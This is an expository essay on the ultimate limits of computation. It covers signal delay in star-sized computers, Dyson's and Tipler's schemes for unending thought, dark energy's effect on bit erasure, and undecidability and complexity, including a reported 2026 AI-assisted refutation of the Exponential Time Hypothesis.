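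The shell could have the same ratio as a brain if its parts took one step every 29 minutes. It would then need about ten days to do what a person does in half a second. To use all the Sun's energy at that pace, it would have to erase 2.3 × 10⁵⁰ bits in each step and would need at least that much memory. At ten carbon atoms per bit, a density Sandberg takes from Drexler's work, the memory would have the mass of about eight Earths, so the solar system has enough material. The shell at 30 kelvin would need nearly 8,000 Earth masses, far more than is available. So a very slow mind could in principle use a star's entire energy output and still be as closely connected as a brain, but only if it gave up most of the efficiency gained by running cold.

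### Why distant parts cannot share one memory

The CAP theorem applies to parts of the shell that work faster than signals can travel between them. While these parts are out of contact, they cannot both answer every request and be sure to agree. Two sides of the shell are out of contact for 29 minutes after every event, even when nothing has broken.

Richard Lipton and Jonathan Sandberg (a different Sandberg) proved a similar result for delay in 1988. Suppose a shared memory holds two numbers, x and y, both 0. One side of the shell sets x to 1 and then reads y. At the same moment, the far side sets y to 1 and then reads x. If each side finishes both steps in under 29 minutes, no signal can have passed between them, so both read 0. This could not happen in a single memory, because one change would have come first, and the side that made the later change would then have read 1. Writing to and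 reading from a truly shared memory must therefore together take at least 29 minutes, whatever the hardware.

Bradbury's *RE: "Web-mediated SETI"* also points out that a processor has to check that no other processor has locked a shared record before changing it, and that the speed of light limits how fast this check can be.

Designers of large computer systems often let copies of data differ for a while and reconcile them later. This works if mistakes can be undone. Two sides of a shell could store different conclusions about a theorem for an hour without harm, but if both decided to use the last of the same fuel, reconciling their records would not bring it back.

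### One slow mind above many fast ones

Sandberg thinks a large mind could cope with delay the way people do. A person's conscious mind takes several hundred milliseconds to act as a whole, while faster systems underneath handle most of perception and movement. People still feel that they did what those systems did. A machine could have more such levels. Slow processes at the top would set goals and resolve conflicts, and would hardly notice their slowness because the work below would continue at full speed. By this reasoning, a mind that reacted as quickly as a person could be 30,000 kilometres across, and a larger one would have to be slower at the top.

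The system would not need many levels. Human consciousness is perhaps 500 times slower than a neuron's basic step. In the shell at 300 kelvin, the slowest processes would need to be 1.7 trillion times slower than the fastest, and five levels, each 500 times slower than the one below, would more than cover that range. The top level could complete about 25 exchanges a day with every part of the shell, which is plenty for deciding where to send a spacecraft or which branch of mathematics to work on next. Although few people would call a government a single mind, governments and companies manage with fewer decisions a day.

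The case against a single mind starts from how capable the shell's parts are. Light crosses 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a patch of shell that size is about as closely connected as a brain. At 300 kelvin, it also receives 41 watts, twice what a human brain uses. The shell contains about 9 × 10²⁴ such patches. If each could think roughly as well as a person, it could do a lifetime's thinking while waiting for the far side to answer a question. By then, its beliefs and plans might have changed, and it might no longer be interested in the question. A person's fast systems, such as reflexes and early vision, cannot form plans of their own. The shell is more like a government than a nervous system because its parts can disagree with the whole.

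The top level also could not settle the matter by reporting that it felt like one mind. Sandberg points out that people still feel unified after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. But in experiments on these patients, each half could respond to things that only it had seen, while the half that could speak made up explanations for what the other had done. People can therefore feel unified despite considerable disunity. Sandberg finds it encouraging that the feeling persists, but this is at least as much a reason to distrust reports of unity.

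The second case seems stronger for a shell whose parts think as well as people. The parts would share some records and perhaps some aims, but no memory that was up to date everywhere. If the designers kept the parts simple and left all the planning to the top level, the shell would have a better claim to be a single mind, but it would think slowly. It might still consider more at once than any smaller mind, since each of its 25 daily exchanges could draw on an enormous amount of work by the parts below. However the parts were arranged, it could not change its mind as a whole in less than 29 minutes.

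### What a society can and cannot escape

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether the computer is a single mind. In 1999 Billy Brown answered Bradbury on the same mailing list, in a post titled *Ultimate Limits to Computation*, like the 2021 paper on quantum gates. Brown accepted that delay limits how many resources can work on one closely connected problem, but argued that most really hard problems do not need close synchronisation. In a search for a new drug, for example, each part of the shell can test its own molecules and report only the promising ones, so a two-day delay would hardly matter.

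Other problems have steps that must happen in order. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit the gain from adding processors. If a millionth of the work has to be sequential, no number of processors can finish it more than a million times faster than one could. The delay is worse if each sequential step needs new information from the whole shell. A million such steps would take 54 years in a shell at 300 kelvin and 5,400 years in the efficient shell at 30 kelvin. Often the shell could avoid this delay by collecting the data in one small region and doing the work there. It would then be using one of its small, fast minds, and the rest of the star's power would help little with that problem.

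A society of minds faces the same limits on heat as a single mind, because it has the same star to draw power from and the same surface to radiate heat from. Bradbury objected to the suggestion that a computer could grow indefinitely if people kept adding processors to the outside of a closely spaced cloud, because this would run into thermodynamic limits. The inner processors' heat has to get out past the outer ones, so the cloud must either run cooler or spread out.

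Speed also limits how large a closely knit society can be. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an *H+ Magazine* article, estimates that a community of minds running 100,000 times as fast as people could have 2.8 billion members. Each tenfold gain in speed cuts the membership a hundredfold, so at 100 million times human speed the community could have only 2,800. The article cites finance as an early sign of this, since the fastest trading programs have to run on computers close to the stock exchange's own. A shell full of fast minds might therefore divide into many small communities that seldom dealt with each other.

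A society therefore mostly shifts the limits rather than removing them. It can have far more computation and storage than one closely connected mind could use, and for problems that divide easily, that is as good as having a larger mind. On other problems, its members still have to wait for each other. The society could keep growing by spreading to other stars, but the nearest is 4.2 light-years away, so sending a question and receiving the answer would take more than eight years.

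## A mind that goes on computing for ever

Spreading to other stars gives a civilisation more energy, but even the smallest stars burn out within about 10¹⁴ years. After that, a mind would have to run on stored energy. Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a finite store could power infinitely many thoughts. If he was right, an intelligence could be unlimited in duration, although it would have to think more and more slowly.

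### Dyson's hibernating mind

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on the structure of its brain, not the material. He supposed that a copy running at a tenth of the temperature would have the same thoughts at a tenth of the speed. Each thought would release a tenth of the heat, because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. The copy would therefore need a hundredth of the power.

Cooling alone does not make the store last for ever, because the mind must also get rid of its heat. Dyson calculated that the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate is proportional to the cube of its temperature, while the heat the mind produces is proportional to the square, so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could lose it. His solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking for a while and then shutting down while its radiator goes on shedding heat.

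In his worked example, the mind's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. When the universe is 100 million times as old as it is now, the mind runs at a thousandth of its present temperature and is awake for a thousandth of the time. Its rate of thinking depends on temperature times the waking fraction, which gives t^(−3/4). Its power depends on temperature squared times the waking fraction, which gives t^(−9/8). If x is the age of the universe divided by its present age, the totals from now on are

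thoughts = ∫ x^(−3/4) dx = 4(x^(1/4) − 1)

energy = ∫ x^(−9/8) dx = 8(1 − x^(−1/8))

One unit is what the mind would think, or use, in 14 billion years at its present pace.

| Age of the universe (now = 1) | Thoughts so far | Energy so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 36 | 5.5 |
| 10⁸ | 396 | 7.2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 39,996 | 7.92 |
| 10²⁴ | about 4 million | 7.992 |
| without end | no limit | 8 |

Any exponent between 1/3 and 1/2 would work in place of 3/8. If the mind cools faster than this range allows, it has only finitely many thoughts, and if it cools more slowly, it needs infinite energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live for ever on the energy the Sun gives off in about eight hours.

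Dyson also wanted the mind's memory to keep growing, since otherwise it would have to erase old memories to make room for new ones. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms cannot grow indefinitely, so he suggested an analog memory, which stores information in a continuously varying quantity such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, the mind could measure that angle to more digits, though the number of digits would grow only as the logarithm of time.

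### Krauss and Starkman's objections

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) argues that Dyson's scheme fails in any universe that expands for ever. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, and a clock uses energy. Any clock with finitely many parts will also eventually break, through heat or a quantum accident, and nobody will be awake to repair it.

Cooling eventually stops working too. A system of fixed size can have only certain energies, with gaps between them. When kT becomes much smaller than the gaps, the system can hardly emit any radiation, so it can't shed its remaining heat. To avoid this, it would have to grow as the universe expands.

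Krauss and Starkman's most general objection is that a finite system must eventually repeat itself or erase information, and each erasure releases energy that the system cannot keep replacing for ever. They accept that a reversible computer might shuffle the same data endlessly, but they don't count that as life.

Dyson argued with them by email for two years. In his online Edge essay *IS LIFE ANALOG OR DIGITAL?*, he concluded that both sides were right, because life cannot last for ever if it is digital but may if it is analog. A digital mind needs fixed components with fixed energy gaps. An analog mind might resemble the intelligent dust cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. Such a cloud could spread out as the universe expanded, so its energy gaps would shrink and it would gain new states.

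This answers the objections about cooling and finite memory, but not the one about broken clocks. It also makes errors harder to correct. A digital machine can push a slightly wrong signal back to 0 or 1, but an analog machine has no fixed values to return to, so small errors can accumulate. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a book about life's place in the cosmos, accepts Dyson's reply but says that his scheme still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

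### The lowest temperature

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists call the cause dark energy. In the simplest theory its density never changes, which would limit both how much energy a mind can collect and how cold the mind can get.

A horizon limits the available energy. Distant galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance. Once they are more than about 18 billion light-years away, they recede faster than light, so nothing they send out from then on can reach us. Krauss and Starkman calculate that light from outside our local supercluster of galaxies will stretch by a factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years. After about two trillion years, nobody here could detect it.

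The horizon also gives off faint thermal radiation, much as a black hole does. The radiation's temperature is ħH/2πk, where H is the rate of expansion. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put the temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 kelvin, will cool below this temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A mind could keep itself colder than the horizon only by running a refrigerator, which takes more energy than it saves.

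Dyson's energy total stays finite only because each thought can take less energy than the one before. With a lowest temperature, every erased bit takes at least a fixed amount. If a mind could turn one kilogram of matter entirely into energy, it could pay for

mc² / (kT ln 2) = 8.99 × 10¹⁶ / (2.56 × 10⁻⁵³) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ erasures

At 300 kelvin, the same kilogram would supply enough energy for only 3 × 10³⁷ bit erasures. The larger figure is still finite, though it would be enough for 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ years of a human brain's activity, even if the brain erased as many bits as its 20 watts allow. Reversible computing would reduce the number of erasures, but not to zero, because the horizon's radiation would keep causing errors.

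Working at the lowest temperature would also be very slow. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that even a civilisation as large as a supercluster would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from one erasure. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that most errors come from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. At 10⁻⁸ kelvin, the energy in a kilogram of mass would be enough for about 9 × 10⁴⁷ erasures.

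### Tipler's Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler made the most explicit claim that a single intelligence could compute without limit. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he described a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Such a universe has only a finite time left, but Tipler argued that life could complete infinitely many computational steps before the end, which he called the Omega Point.

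Suppose a mind has one second left. It takes a million steps in the first half second, another million in the next quarter second, and so on. The remaining time can be halved infinitely many times, so the mind takes infinitely many steps within one second.

To keep this up, the mind must double its speed at every halving, and the Margolus–Levitin bound requires it to double its energy too. Dyson had considered a collapsing universe and rejected it because a mind would need infinite energy there. Tipler answered that the collapse would supply it. If the universe shrank faster in some directions than in others, radiation would become hotter in those directions, and engines could run on the temperature difference. *The Beginning and the End* quotes David Deutsch's summary, in which memory, computing steps and energy are all unlimited even though the universe is finite in space and time.

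Tipler's theory also deals with signal delay. Distances shrink as the universe collapses, and if the collapse happened in the right way, signals could cross the whole universe infinitely many times. Every part could then keep exchanging signals with every other part, so all life could in principle become one mind.

Both the energy and the contact depend on the collapse, so the Omega Point theory fails in a universe that expands for ever. Accelerating expansion is therefore strong evidence against it. Even in a collapsing universe, the mind would have to work at densities for which nobody has a tested theory of gravity, using matter that nobody knows how to compute with. The theory shows that infinitely many steps could in principle fit into a finite time, but it gives little reason to expect that this will happen.

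### The universe's total

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd estimated how many operations the universe can have performed since the Big Bang. He took the energy of all the matter near enough for its light to have reached us, divided by ħ to get a maximum rate, and multiplied by the age of the universe. Leaving out small factors, he got

(ρc² × c³t³) × (1/ħ) × t = ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations

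where ρ is the density of matter, about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, and t is about 10¹⁰ years. That matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or the universe about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. All the computers people had built by then had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Nearly all of these operations are particles moving and colliding. The total depends on the same assumption about distinct states as Lloyd's figure for one kilogram. Lloyd and Reilly still used the 10¹²⁰ figure in 2025.

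In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculated a limit on future computation by imagining a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. They can usefully go only halfway to the horizon, because radiation from farther away would never get back. They can therefore use only an eighth of the volume within the horizon, and the expansion of the universe stretches the returning radiation until only an eighth of its energy is left. The civilisation would collect about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits at the horizon's temperature.

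The machines could instead compute where they are and send home only the results. But they would have to finish before losing contact, and Krauss and Starkman estimate that the machines would process only about a sixth as many bits. Their paper is the source of the 600-year limit on Moore's law that Markov considered too distant to be useful.

The past and future totals are similar because both depend on the universe's energy and on timescales of roughly ten billion years. But Lloyd counted all operations, while Krauss and Starkman assumed that processing each bit releases heat, so their total does not limit the number of reversible steps.

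### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues used the falling temperature to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. A joule can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits at the horizon's temperature as at today's 3 kelvin. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore claim its territory and sleep until the universe had cooled. This is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the biological term for sleeping through a hot season. By this reasoning, the energy in the Earth's mass could eventually power more computing than the energy in the whole observable universe could today.

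If a supercluster-sized civilisation worked at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, its matter would last 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years and supply the energy for about 10⁹³ bit erasures. A message would take 326 million years to cross it, but there would be time for more than 10³⁶ crossings. The civilisation could perhaps be one very slow mind if it never needed to react to anything quickly.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found that Sandberg and colleagues' argument for waiting mistakenly relies on an implicit assumption that a civilisation must dump its waste entropy into the background radiation. Erasing information uses up negentropy, the difference between the most entropy a system could have and the entropy it actually has. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

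A civilisation with a hot rock and a cold rock, for example, can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits and put the entropy into the cold rock. It can do this until both rocks reach the same temperature. Since it releases nothing into space, it loses nothing by starting early. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, so a civilisation can do a lot of computing before waiting becomes worthwhile.

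Waiting pays only after a civilisation has gained control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to one temperature. For a store with heat capacity C that is r times as hot as the sky, the number of bits it can then erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (r − 1 − ln r)

If r is 10, the bracket is 6.7. If the civilisation first waits for the sky to become ten times colder, r rises to 100 and the bracket to 94. If it instead used the difference at once, and then used each small new difference as it arose, it would gain almost nothing beyond the 6.7.

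Bennett and colleagues note that their model leaves out some effects, such as the limits of insulation. But their main point seems right, and it makes sleeping aliens a poor explanation for an empty sky. Stars that nobody controls are wasting negentropy now, so a civilisation has a reason to expand and take control of them. The correction changes when a civilisation should compute, but a lowest temperature still makes its total number of erasures finite.

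### If dark energy is changing

The lowest temperature is about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin if dark energy stays constant. In March 2025, the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. Combined with other observations, the team's data favoured a changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which measurements of exploding stars were included. Physicists usually want five to claim a discovery. Later that year, a recalibration of the exploding-star data behind the 4.2 figure reduced it to 3.2. In January 2026, the Dark Energy Survey reported that a model with changing dark energy fitted its six years of galaxy images no better than one with constant dark energy.

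The evidence is credible, but it describes the past. How much a mind could compute depends on how dark energy behaves in the future, and according to *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), life could not continue forever under most of the competing models.

| Future of dark energy | Effect on the universe | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | lowest temperature near 10⁻³⁰ K | finitely many erasures |
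| Weakens but levels off above zero | a lower minimum and a more distant horizon | more erasures, but still finitely many |
| Fades to nothing | no lowest temperature | Dyson's scheme might work for an analog mind |
| Becomes negative | the expansion reverses | Tipler's theory gets the collapse it needs |
| Grows stronger | the horizon closes in and gets warmer | far fewer erasures |

If dark energy grew stronger, it would be better to compute early. Krauss and Starkman found that scattered machines could then process up to 10¹⁰ times as much information as a central one that collected energy first.

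In 2025 Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted the new data with a model in which the universe ends in a collapse about 20 billion years from now. That would meet only one of Tipler's conditions, because life would still have to spread through the universe and control how it collapsed. Even if dark energy faded away, Dyson's scheme would not be safe, because a hibernating mind would still need a clock that never failed.

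## The universal computer and the problems it cannot solve

Even a mind with unlimited time, energy and memory would be unable to solve some problems. The limits are mathematical, and Alan Turing identified such limits in a 1936 paper, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

### One machine that can do the work of all others

Turing wanted to define exactly what a person can work out by following rules with pencil and paper. His imaginary machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a short table of rules. At each step, the machine finds the row for its current state and the symbol under the head. The row gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. This is a complete machine with two states, A and B:

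| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | stop |

If it starts in state A on a tape full of 0s, it writes four 1s and stops after six steps.

Turing noticed that such a table can be written as a string of symbols on the tape of another machine. He designed a universal machine that reads the description of any other machine and carries out its rules one by one. The universal machine's own table never changes, but with enough tape and time the machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do, though more slowly. Modern computers work on the same principle, which is why a phone can play chess and work out taxes with the same chip.

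The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a clerk could carry out by following rules. Nobody has found a counterexample. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (Ord, 2024) distinguishes this from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine. The physical thesis is a claim about the laws of nature, and it could turn out to be false.

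Quantum computers are subject to the same limits on what can be computed as ordinary computers. An ordinary computer can simulate n qubits by keeping track of 2ⁿ numbers, which may take impractically long but gives the same results. For this reason, Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue against the popular idea that quantum computers would exceed Turing's limits and so produce a superintelligence.

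### Are people already universal?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues from universality that people can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. People can follow any program, given paper and time, and they can also invent and criticise explanations. Deutsch thinks that a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that any mind that has it is a "universal explainer", which can in principle understand whatever can be understood. On this view, a superior mind could be faster than a person and remember more, but people could make up the difference by using computers.

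Deutsch's argument is weak where it moves from computing to understanding. If an AI performed 10¹⁵ operations in one second, a person working through them by hand at one operation per second would need 32 million years. The person would end up with the AI's answer but might have no idea why it was right. Deutsch rests his case on creativity as well as on rule-following, but nobody has defined an explainer precisely enough to prove a theorem about it like Turing's. The evidence is that people have kept finding explanations so far, but one would expect the same if some explanations were beyond their reach and they had found only others.

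Deutsch replies that believing in facts people could never explain is like believing in the supernatural. This seems too strong, because something could obey ordinary laws and still have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 19 months. Mathematicians may well find a shorter version, but this cannot always work, because logicians have shown that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

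Even if Deutsch is right that other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, the difference could be huge. A person who needs a million years to understand something will in practice never understand it. His argument is about what people can understand in principle, and doesn't limit how far another mind could surpass them in speed, capacity, reliability or endurance.

### Why no program can predict every program

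Some programs finish and others run for ever. It would be useful to have a program, here called HALT, that could always tell which. HALT would take the text of any program and an input for it, and after a finite time would output either "stops" or "runs for ever". Turing's result implies that HALT can't exist, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose HALT exists. Use it to write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program P and asks HALT what P does when its input is its own text.
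2. If HALT outputs "stops", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If HALT outputs "runs for ever", CONTRARY stops.
3. Now give CONTRARY its own text. If HALT outputs "stops", CONTRARY loops for ever. If HALT outputs "runs for ever", CONTRARY stops. HALT is wrong either way.

So any candidate for HALT gives a wrong answer, or no answer, in at least one case. The proof doesn't depend on how fast or large the computer is, so it applies equally to a planet-sized one.

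No program can determine whether every possible program will stop, but many cases can be settled. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. A program can also correctly sort many others into "stops" and "runs for ever" if it may answer "don't know" for the rest. The problem is solvable for every program with a fixed amount of memory, because a program with M bits must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ steps. But for 400 bits, 2ᴹ is already more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated the whole universe has performed so far.

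Some halting questions are hard because they are equivalent to famous mathematical problems. Consider a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A similar program exists for the Riemann Hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof implies that it runs forever. An intelligence could keep settling such questions forever, but no single method could settle them all.

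### A ceiling on growth

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a Turing machine with n states can run on a blank tape before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. The answer is the Busy Beaver function, BB(n). Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the two-state machine above runs for the maximum of 6 steps. BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers proved this by showing that each of the 63 trillion possible five-state machines either stops within that many steps or never stops. BB(6) is larger than 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on, with fifteen tens in all.

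No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it could be used to solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Any function that grows faster than BB could also serve as the step limit, so no such function is computable either.

Ord applies this to physics. Imagine a lamp whose nth interval between flashes, measured in seconds, grows faster than BB(n). Someone could time the nth interval, run an n-state machine for that many steps and learn whether it ever stops. The lamp and an ordinary computer would together solve the halting problem. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, such a lamp is impossible, although it wouldn't obviously break any known law about speed or energy. The same argument applies to every directly measurable quantity. Ord also derives a limit on how slowly a quantity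 can grow without bound, and similar limits on how quickly or slowly a quantity can approach a fixed value.

The argument is valid, but it depends on an unproven thesis and covers only what someone can measure directly. The longest time a universal computer can run before halting on an input of n symbols grows as fast as BB, but nobody can measure that maximum directly. Ord accepts that the limits would add little in practice if the reachable universe is finite. An intelligence would meet other limits much earlier. Even if it gathered matter in every direction at the speed of light, it could grow only with the cube of time in the long run, which is far slower than BB.

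### Guessing a key

Many problems are solvable in principle but would take far too long. One example is guessing an encryption key by trying every possibility. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

Bremermann derived a limit of 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second from the energy in a kilogram of matter. Suppose, very generously, that a computer at this limit could test one key for each bit it processed.

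| Key length | Possible keys | Time for one kilogram | Time for the mass of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² seconds | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ seconds |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ years | 2.4 minutes |
| 512 bits | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 3 × 10⁹⁶ years | 5 × 10⁷¹ years |

The 2.4-minute figure is misleading because Bremermann's limit does not account for heat. If each test erased one bit at room temperature, trying all the 256-bit keys would take 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, about 600 trillion times the energy in the Earth's mass. Only a reversible computer could avoid this. Even a reversible computer could not try all the 512-bit keys, because 10¹²⁰ operations would test only about one key in 10³⁴.

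These figures limit guessing, but they don't limit someone who finds a weakness in the cipher. The question is therefore which problems have a better method than trying every possibility.

### P, NP and conjectured limits

Computer scientists call a problem easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of such problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as Sudoku puzzles of any size. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

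A standard example is 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches, each on or off, and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and is obeyed if at least one of those switches is in its named position. A rule might require that switch 4 be on or switch 7 be off. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ settings. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that some problems in NP are as hard as any problem in the class, and 3-SAT is one of them. An easy method for 3-SAT would therefore give an easy method for every problem in NP.

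Most researchers expect that no such method exists, but nobody has come close to proving it. "There's no road map," the complexity theorist Michael Sipser said in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the 1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur proved that it was also in P.

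The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, every method for solving 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number above zero. P ≠ NP would still allow a method that took 2^√n steps, which for 10,000 switches is 2¹⁰⁰ instead of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ needed to try every setting. Hundreds of papers have since used ETH to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

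### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had refuted ETH. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Both algorithms count the settings that obey all the rules in about

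2^(C n log log n / √log n) steps

where C is a constant. The exponent is n divided by something that grows without limit, so for large enough n it falls below cn, however small c is.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. There are three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Counting them would be easier if the rules shared no switch, because one could then count the settings for each group of switches separately and multiply. So the method changes the puzzle gradually, using a parameter T. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The scores of all the settings then add up to 5 − 2T.

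At T = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so extending it back to T = 0 gives 5, the correct count. In large puzzles the line becomes a complicated curve, and most of the proof shows that the method can recover this curve from a few places where the puzzle nearly splits.

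Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist who had long doubted ETH, agreed to help organise an independent review (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). They stressed that their involvement was not a certification, and no verdict seems to have appeared by the end of November. Some researchers therefore remained cautious. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), for example, refers to "candidate refutations".

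The refutation is still very likely correct. The two companies published separate proofs, and Lean checked OpenAI's, though for a slightly weaker bound. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists two simplified proofs that other researchers posted within days. Fortnow had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume ETH was false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another proof, only 18 pages long, in November. They had used ChatGPT extensively but said the main ideas were their own.

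The new algorithms are useless in practice. If C were 3, the formula would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. Dias and Lima worked through the constants in OpenAI's strongest proof and found that, for puzzles with a few rules per switch, it guarantees no gain until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's own models. Even with one rule per switch, a puzzle would need at least about 10¹²⁶ rules before the improved algorithm beat the best existing methods. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe could hold only about 10¹²⁰ bits, too few to write such a puzzle down.

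The result also doesn't carry over to every hard problem. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through n cities), because translating it into 3-SAT takes too many switches. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected network. The natural translation takes about n log n switches, which more than cancels the gain.

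An older conjecture may replace ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms aren't that fast, so many results that depended on ETH can rest on this hypothesis instead, with slightly weaker bounds.

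| Claim | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | proved |
| 3-SAT is not in P (P ≠ NP) | open, and most researchers believe it |
| 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps (Satisfiability Hypothesis) | open |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps (ETH) | almost certainly false |

In Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, Impagliazzo says that the refutation does not threaten computer security, but that later work building on it might. The lesson for forecasting is that an unproved limit can turn out not to exist, even when hundreds of papers rely on it.

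### Why quantum search gains only a square root

A quantum computer can put all N keys into one combination, but measuring that combination gives a random key. The computer therefore cannot try all the keys at once and pick out the right one, although many people believe it can. To make the right key likely, it has to increase that key's amplitude, the quantity whose square is the probability.

Lov Grover found a way to do this in 1996. With four keys, each starts with amplitude ½. The computer checks the combination once, which changes the right key's amplitude to −½. It then reflects each amplitude about the average of the four, which is now ¼, so that a becomes ½ − a. The three wrong keys go to 0 and the right one goes to 1, so one check is enough to find it. When the number of keys, N, is large, each check adds only about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude, and the search takes about 0.79√N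 checks.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can do much better. A single check has to spread its amplitude over N keys, so a typical key gets only about 1/√N. After t checks, the computer's state differs by at most about 2t/√N from its state if no key were right. The computer can detect the right key only if this difference is substantial, so t has to be on the order of √N.

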